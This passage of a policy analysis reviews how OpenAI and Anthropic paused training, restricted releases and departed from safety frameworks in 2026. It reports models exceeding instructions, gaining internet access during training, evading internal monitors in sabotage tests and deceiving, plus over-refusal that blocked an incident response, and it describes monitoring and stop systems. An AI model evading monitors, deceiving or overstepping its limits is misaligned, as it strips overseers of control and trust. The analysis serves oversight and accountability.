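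Harmless mistakes inside a company can be irreversible too. In another internal test, a model was told to post its results only to OpenAI's Slack, but it also posted them to a public code-sharing site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but participants in a public contest had already used the method in their own entries. Other companies have had more serious incidents. Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had hacked real systems during tests, all linked to the testing firm Irregular, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Meta was still developing its model at the time, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office.

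An unreleased model is also worth stealing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos, then its top model. Anthropic doesn't plan to release the internal model, but still has to protect its weights.

Staff can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster, though it doesn't believe the pace has doubled yet. A company that delayed every release by a year could still get this speedup, and its rivals and the government might not know how far ahead it was.

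### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has disclosed more interruptions to its training and internal use than any other company. This table lists the main ones, the rule that applied to each, and what allowed work to resume.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Rule | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a long-running model | No threshold; a decision after staff saw failures | New monitoring, which OpenAI tested on replays of the failures |
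| July, after the break-in | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet | No threshold; a response to the incident | Case-by-case review under stronger isolation |
| After the break-in, for two weeks | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | No clause clearly required it | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | The framework's rule for Critical models, applied provisionally | Moving each workload to an environment that met the controls |
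| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Probably the same rule, plus a new demand for evidence of alignment | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | No threshold; a response to an alert from the new monitoring | An investigation and two further layers of network blocking |

The long-running model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI had let a limited group of staff use it. They saw it work around restrictions in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI then built a monitor that tracks a whole task, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more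 of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed the failures it knew about, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, since OpenAI had used the known ones to design the safeguards.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped the riskiest activity, then decided what could safely continue. It fairly quickly let models run code again under tighter restrictions, and reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to harden the research environments, test them with attacks, and extend monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August but did not give its dates.

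The Preparedness Framework probably didn't require the RL pause. The main model in the break-in was comparable in size to Sol, which OpenAI rates High, and a High model needs only security controls during development. Those controls had plainly been too weak, so the framework gave OpenAI a reason to improve them, but it didn't require the company to stop training while it did so. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also connects the pause to Astra, noting that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing once a model became Critical. But OpenAI didn't reach even a provisional conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August. If the RL pause began soon after the break-in, as OpenAI's later account suggests, it began because of an accident, before the Critical threshold became relevant.

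The framework had a clearer effect from 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to tools and networks, and stronger protection for the weights. It also extended monitoring from RL training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

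This is one of the best examples of a written rule changing what a company did. OpenAI had promised in 2025 that a Critical model would need safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", and sixteen months later it held back work on its most valuable new model. The framework's effect can't be completely separated from that of the break-in, which had already shown that OpenAI's research systems weren't secure and might have led it to do much the same anyway. But OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra than to most other models, although Astra had played no part in the break-in, and the provisional rating is the only obvious reason for the difference.

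OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run, which was for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer. It wanted to do smaller training runs first to check its safeguards and collect more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed Astra's Critical rating. It said only that new safety and security requirements were in place, and didn't publish the requirements or the evidence that the run met them. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. OpenAI may have moved the most valuable run to the new environments ahead of them, although it had promised in August to give priority to safety and alignment work.

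On 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, an agent in an information-search training task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞. The isolation OpenAI had built over the summer therefore didn't fully block internet access, but monitoring detected the failure before anything serious seems to have happened.

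The delay of two and a half hours is harder to explain. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm applies only to top-priority alerts, and OpenAI may have given this one a lower priority. If it was top priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

The safety, security and research teams can interrupt a single activity, but OpenAI didn't say in its August and September announcements who ordered the longer pauses or who approved the restart on 28 August. Management presumably made both decisions. OpenAI didn't publish its guidelines on safety cases for RL runs, which give senior leaders vetoes, until 28 September, during the second pause.

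### What the pauses and the monitoring cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). If a group of agents uses 1,000 GPU-hours of inference, monitoring them takes about 200 more.

Monitoring increases the computing needed for a whole training run by less than 20%, because it doesn't apply to the computing that updates the weights. If half of an RL run's computing goes to running the model and half to updating it, monitoring adds 20% of one half, or 10% of the total. The real split varies from run to run, and OpenAI says the overhead also varies substantially.

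OpenAI limits the cost by checking in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a unit of text, often part of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to larger, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence. Before the summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored all other runs in which models used tools, so the new rule was expensive partly because it covered much more.

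Using a fifth more computing power to monitor a training run is a serious burden for a company that is short of it. Those chips could otherwise serve paying customers or train a model faster. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

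OpenAI hasn't published a figure for how much money or research time it lost to the pauses. It also loses the work that a paused model would have done. After OpenAI took the long-running model away from its staff, an employee who posts as roon wrote that it had done so "at expense to internal acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*). Roon thought this boded well for safety. Mowshowitz agreed that the decision was good news, but thought it was bad news that anyone would be pleasantly surprised by it.

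The company that pauses bears these burdens, while its competitors can carry on. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. This was a strong claim, because Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its guardrails may well have been better than OpenAI's, but its Risk Report gave reasons for more caution than before.

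By September, OpenAI was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Sam Altman discussed the idea at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui, but agreement looked difficult. The frontier companies had already signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped developing stronger models.

### OpenAI's rules since November

On 18 November OpenAI published the fullest account so far of how it controls models before release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may check the decision at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process.

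During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think anyone can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind three layers of containment, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for weaknesses in those layers. It monitors all inference by frontier models. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts the security team and stops the work automatically. The automatic stop is a sensible correction after September, when people took two and a half hours to stop the work.

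A system called Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page dates to 9 November, lets staff stop research workloads from one place. A model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the order. Control Room works on the system that runs the models, so it can stop an experiment even if the researcher didn't build in a stop function. If Control Room itself fails, the frontier models' output stops too. OpenAI is trying to bring the delay down to zero, but this would help little, because in September nearly all the time went on human review and decisions before the stop was ordered.

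OpenAI gives good reasons for being strict at this stage. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training or had its release reviews. Researchers may also run it on a much larger scale than customers do. In one project, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Nobody looks at most of the actions a model takes during training.

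Internal deployment begins when employees can use the model outside this isolation, for example in their own version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. It tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of real work in Codex, its programming tool, to see how the new model would behave in the same situations. The model has the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as the public version. Employees using Codex must normally also turn on an automatic check that sends risky actions back to them for review.

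These tests partly meet the Future of Life Institute's recommendation on internal use. Their main weakness is that outsiders can't tell what counts as passing. The account of the rules in 日本時事新聞 gives no maximum rate of misbehaviour and no minimum standard for the monitoring. Review by the SAG, the company's main safety body, is also optional. The SAG "may" check a decision, so a model could move into internal use without its review.

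For external deployment, OpenAI adds more safety tests, a system card and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders. It also reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Internal deployment is therefore partly a trial for release, so it matters more that staff record the failures they see.

OpenAI says it investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the SAG settles disagreements, so an employee who wants to publish a failure can make the case to people outside the team responsible for it.

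### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rules for internal use rely more on judgement and publication. Its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves deployment decisions, which can include letting staff use a new model. But the policy doesn't list tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, or require a formal review of every new internal model.

In October 2024, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a combination of access controls and monitoring when staff used a model that called for level 3 protections. Anthropic dropped such lists for future models in its 2026 rewrite because it had found them "overly rigid". The rewrite focuses instead on what argument a developer could make for safety. This leaves room for better methods, but gives employees fewer fixed requirements to cite if they think the company is starting to use a model too soon.

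Anthropic monitors internal use. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, along with checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring. The report describes the Claude Code monitoring as "offline", which normally means the system examines activity afterwards, whereas OpenAI's monitoring can interrupt a model while it is working. Anthropic hasn't published an overhead figure comparable to OpenAI's 20%, so the two companies' overheads can't be compared.

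Anthropic's 30-day duty to publish an analysis covers internal models that could be significantly riskier, either through misalignment in high-stakes settings or by automating research. Its Risk Reports automatically cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for making that decision. If staff began using a model heavily on 1 March and Anthropic decided on 1 April that it was significantly riskier, the public might not see the analysis until 1 May. By then the model could have done two months of work on its successor. The duty is still valuable because without it Anthropic could use such a model for up to six months before covering it in a Risk Report.

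Anthropic's next Risk Report must also review any decision to deploy such a model internally between reports, explaining how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. This requirement gives executives a reason to keep good records and avoid decisions that would be embarrassing to explain. But Anthropic writes the review itself, and the review can't undo anything the model has already done.

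OpenAI now requires a review before internal use, but it hasn't promised to publish the result if it never releases the model. Anthropic promises to publish, but possibly after weeks of use. Each company could usefully adopt the other's practice, so that it reviews a model before staff rely on it and soon afterwards tells outsiders why it went ahead.

Much less is public about Google DeepMind. Google doesn't appear to have explained whether it would treat a large RL run as high-risk internal use, which would bring the run under its rules on remaining risk. It also doesn't appear to have disclosed who can stop a run, how long that would take, how much of its internal use it monitors or whether it has ever paused training for safety reasons. Google may have good controls that it doesn't describe, since many companies keep such details private for security. But outsiders know OpenAI's response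 times partly because OpenAI reported its failures, and they have nothing similar to judge Google by.

### Has any company declined to start a pretraining run?

There is no known case of a frontier developer declining to start a pretraining run on safety grounds. OpenAI held back a planned RL run, and its second pause covered training and evaluation in general, perhaps including pretraining, but the work went ahead after both pauses. Anthropic is withholding Model 2 but has already trained it, and in August the company was not slowing development broadly. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he didn't present this as a safety decision.

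A company might have privately decided against a pretraining run because of its framework. Executives choose which runs get chips and money long before the public hears of them, and they can drop a plan for several reasons at once. A developer worried about losing investors or staff might prefer to blame the cost. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence about what companies decide privately, but nobody can point to a framework that has prevented a pretraining run.

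The frameworks' design helps explain this. Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, but a pretraining run starts without a model to test. Pretraining is also less dangerous in the short term than RL with tools, so a company that wants to prevent another break-in has good reason to pause RL first.

Pretraining still matters because it largely determines what RL can build on. A company that waits to strengthen security until a model becomes dangerous during RL will already hold weights that a thief could copy and train further. Anthropic's original promise to have security ready before training addressed this risk, but its current policy makes no equivalent unconditional promise. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases apply to RL runs.

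OpenAI's pauses don't seem to have slowed pretraining over the year as a whole. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) used OpenAI's published figures to calculate how quickly the company's base models were getting better at predicting text. The models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

OpenAI has since proposed a rule that could apply at this stage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company called for limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Developers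 can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to work as an agent, so a limit on perplexity could stop a run much earlier than a test of hacking skill could.

The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and says its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

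## When have safety findings delayed or stopped a release?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made five major decisions to restrict, delay or cancel releases because of safety findings. Withholding a finished model is usually harder for a company than pausing one in training, because customers are ready to pay for it and a rival may be about to release something similar.

A restriction on a release was required if the company would have broken a published rule by releasing the model without it. Otherwise, the restriction was management's choice, even if there were good reasons for it. Some decisions were partly required and partly discretionary, because a framework can require safeguards without specifying what they are or how long to spend on them.

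| Decision | Finding | Did a published threshold require it? | Delay or restriction | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out significant help with weapons | Yes | Level 3 safeguards; no known delay | Opus 4, with filters |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exceptional hacking ability | No | Access for about 50 organisations | Fable 5, with safeguards, in June |
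| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical hacking ability | It required safeguards, but not a particular delay or limit on access | Some weeks; advanced hacking for selected users only | Astra, on 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding instructions | Probably not | Release cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Misuse filters below Anthropic's standard | Apparently not | No general release until the filters improve | Apparently nothing new by early December |

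### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its level 3 protections, which included filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security for the model's weights. The threshold for level 3 was that a model could give people with basic technical training significant help in making such weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that Opus 4 met the threshold. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet.

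Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. So although Anthropic called the decision "precautionary and provisional", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who were responsible for it, couldn't have released Opus 4 under the old level 2 protections without breaking the policy. On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at level 2.

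This is the clearest case of a published threshold determining how a company released a model. The safeguards were also a fairly small burden on Anthropic's business, since everyone could still use Opus 4 and few customers need help with the subjects the filters blocked. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance, so it never had to choose between following its policy and launching the model.

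### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could protect their software against AI cyberattacks. The partners included Apple and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

AllMind AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, a news summary, reports that in tests the model found thousands of serious security flaws, 99% of which were still unfixed. It also produced a working attack on the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model and donated $100 million in usage credits.

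The unfixed flaws were a good reason to wait, because if everyone had been able to use the model, attackers could have found the same flaws while the software's makers were still repairing them. But the restriction was management's choice. Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require it, because the policy has no threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic also assesses its models under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, but it doesn't appear to have given that document as its reason.

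On 9 June, Anthropic announced two versions of a successor (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed requests on certain topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests passed on were harmless. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic gave it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

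Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Some critics concluded that the warning was marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see Anthropic's statements about its releases as scare-mongering. Futurism compares the Mythos announcement to an older story about the company, in which Dario Amodei held back a powerful model in 2022 and let OpenAI get the acclaim with ChatGPT.

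The short delay fits the critics' view, but it also fits Anthropic's, since the company added new safeguards to the version it released. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said in April how good the safeguards would have to be, so nobody outside the company could check whether Fable 5 met the standard or whether Anthropic had lowered it.

Anthropic used both rules and discretion for the next versions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its policy therefore required it to keep its existing protections, and Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. No threshold applied to hacking. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" there and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work, but it also began letting all Fable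 users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic can tighten or loosen its limits on hacking with each model without amending its policy.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, has thresholds for hacking. Part of OpenAI's evidence for rating Astra Critical came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

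When OpenAI first suspected a Critical rating on 7 August, its framework barred it from releasing Astra unless it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The framework didn't specify how long that work should take. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after what a spokesperson called a delay of "a certain number of weeks". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports the spokesperson's explanation that the company paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in, then took extra time to make sure that the launch was safe. Only the extra time clearly follows from the framework.

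OpenAI limited access to Astra's most dangerous skills. Only a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, could use all of its hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. When Astra uses tools, a monitor checks its reasoning and actions, and can stop the task or ask a ChatGPT user to review it. The threshold required safeguards, but management chose which ones to use and decided that they were good enough.

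OpenAI released Astra despite finding that it was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When told to carry out certain acts of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI disclosed this but noted that it had mostly seen the problem when it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Releasing Astra may have been a reasonable trade-off, but the framework sets no minimum for how easily people must be able to monitor a model, so OpenAI was free to decide for itself.

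### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was cancelling the release because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for further directions, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

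Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model to date". In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol had tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure suggests that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions. Its thresholds describe what a model can do, while OpenAI's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was about how the model tended to behave. The framework mentions deception as an example of "undermining safeguards", one of five areas it lists for further research. But it sets no thresholds for those areas, so a bad result in one of them doesn't oblige OpenAI to hold a model back.

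The faults could still have led OpenAI to conclude that the cybersecurity rule in its framework barred the release. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor, which is likely, OpenAI needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk. On 1 September it had written that models with this ability need "a very high standard for alignment", and a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions arguably falls short of that.

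OpenAI doesn't appear to have given this reason publicly. It also doesn't appear to have published a cybersecurity rating for the model, how often the model deceived people, or what rate would have been acceptable. The decision was therefore probably discretionary, based on a standard OpenAI had described only in general terms. By cancelling the release, OpenAI went further than it had with GPT-6 Astra, even though its written rules gave it less reason to.

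The public might never have learned of the decision without the newspaper report, because the framework's promise to publish test results applies only to models that OpenAI releases. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much better its behaviour had to be for it to be released.

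### Anthropic's pause on new models

Anthropic announced its latest delays on 30 November 2026, in an essay by Amodei. News reports sometimes merged three separate decisions:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until it could improve its filters against misuse. It had found that they "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.
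- It delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting how staff could use it during further testing and work on monitoring and controls.
- It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the public release was delayed by six weeks, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) report that the six-week delay was to pretraining. Releases seem to be paused until the filters improve, with no set end date.

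Anthropic doesn't appear to have said it activated any part of its scaling policy in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. Johnson, Lotz and ABC News don't mention a model crossing any threshold.

It would also be difficult to find a duty to pause in Anthropic's policy. The original promise to pause is no longer there, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, but Amodei stressed that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first it installed. In November it held itself to a higher standard by requiring filters good enough for a more capable model.

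The pause doesn't seem to apply to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had made available to all users three weeks earlier, on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse made this possible. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but organisations have to apply for access to it. Amodei wrote that the pause on new releases was recent but didn't date it, so it could have begun before or after Fable 5.2's release. Either way, Anthropic presumably considers its filters adequate for Fable 5.2 but not for a stronger model.

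Anthropic hasn't identified the models it is holding back or explained how the filters fell short. One could be Model 2, the internal model that Axios reported it already had no plan to release in August. If so, the pause would have changed little for that model. But Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back some launches, so the pause must have affected at least one model the company intended to release.

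Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is the closest any frontier developer is known to have come to declining a run on safety grounds, though Anthropic still intends to start it. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. But smaller research projects have continued, and he expects them to make up some of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which relays TechCrunch.

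Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much lower estimate of the effect. A model from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose customers by launching a product six weeks late even if the research behind it barely slows down.

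### Other reasons to hold a model back

Companies also have reasons for restraint that they may not mention. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he thinks, circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

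Anthropic's reputation was under pressure in November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. When Anthropic announced its delays, its shares rose 15.9% in a day. The rise may have had other causes, but investors clearly didn't treat the delays as a disaster.

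Reputation probably doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic also reassigned many of its staff, which few outsiders would notice. It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. By September it had already transferred around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a delay without reassigning so many staff.

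Anthropic may also have discovered something that it didn't want to describe. Nolan reported rumours that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, though some experts dismissed the rumours as exaggerated. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Amodei had denied that pretraining was postponed because of a security incident or credible concern about one. But a discovery of this kind isn't an incident, and it would be a good reason to want better filters before releasing a stronger model. Neither company has confirmed a connection.

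Government pressure had its clearest effect on Fable 5, which the US government suspended in June although Anthropic wanted to sell it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic seems to have influenced the government instead, since Engadget credits Project Glasswing with prompting the White House to rethink AI regulation. Before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release, according to Channels TV.

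By August, OpenAI had good reason to fear that officials would intervene if it released a dangerous model. It told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, but a White House official described this to Axios as voluntary, and there is no sign that the government ordered the delay. The threat of a suspension may have made OpenAI more careful, but the Critical threshold was sufficient reason to delay by itself.

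Legal exposure is also hard to separate from the written rules. Under California's Senate Bill 53, releasing Astra without adequate safeguards could have led to legal trouble as well as embarrassment. For GPT-6.1 Astra, whose deception probably crossed no line in the framework, the risk would have been an ordinary lawsuit. If the model had caused harm, OpenAI's own test results would have shown that the company knew about the problem. Avoiding legal risk is a plausible motive, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision.

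Restricting access can also be good for business. OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, and some potential customers are probably among those with full access to Astra's abilities. But strict limits can drive customers away. Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model while responding to the July attack because Anthropic's models refused to help.

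A shortage of computing power may have made it easier for OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, since demand for the previous version was already straining its capacity. But OpenAI could have run the new model on the same chips in place of the old one, so a shortage wouldn't have required it to cancel the release. A shortage explains Anthropic's pause even less well, because on 9 November Anthropic cut the price of its Fable models and offered a faster mode. A company too short of chips to launch new models would have had little reason to do either.

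## Where have companies departed from their published frameworks?

Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes did more in 2026 than their written rules required. Companies have also done less than they promised, and these cases differ a lot, though critics tend to call them all violations. A company breaks a rule when it doesn't do something the text requires. It follows only the letter of a rule when its conduct fits the words but not their evident purpose. In other cases, the company does something risky that no rule covers. Rewriting a rule before it applies is different from all three, though the effect may be similar.

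| Case | Charge | Company's reply | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Skipped the joint safety board | A denial, then an admission | Broken rule, though not yet a public one |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card three weeks late | The release was "experimental" | Letter only, at best |
| xAI's framework, May 2025 | Missed its own deadline by three months | No known explanation | Broken rule |
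| Anthropic's biological filters, May 2025 to April 2026 | Filters off for about 50,000 people | Disclosed the failure; thinks harm very unlikely | Broken rule |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No safety documentation for six weeks | An adviser said xAI had tested it | No framework in force |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Missing safeguards against misalignment | The rule didn't apply to this model | Disputed; probably a broken rule |
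| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Missing discussion of risk | Published a risk report on the model | Probably none |
| Research model in the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI should have rated it Critical | Gave its first Critical rating to Astra | Disputed |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | No published risk tiers | "Confident" that it complied with the law | Disputed; letter only, at best |

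### Rules that companies broke

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft described the board publicly in 2023 and cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through its review. But in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

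When The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4. It later acknowledged that Bing had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected a related allegation that Sam Altman kept the test from OpenAI's directors.

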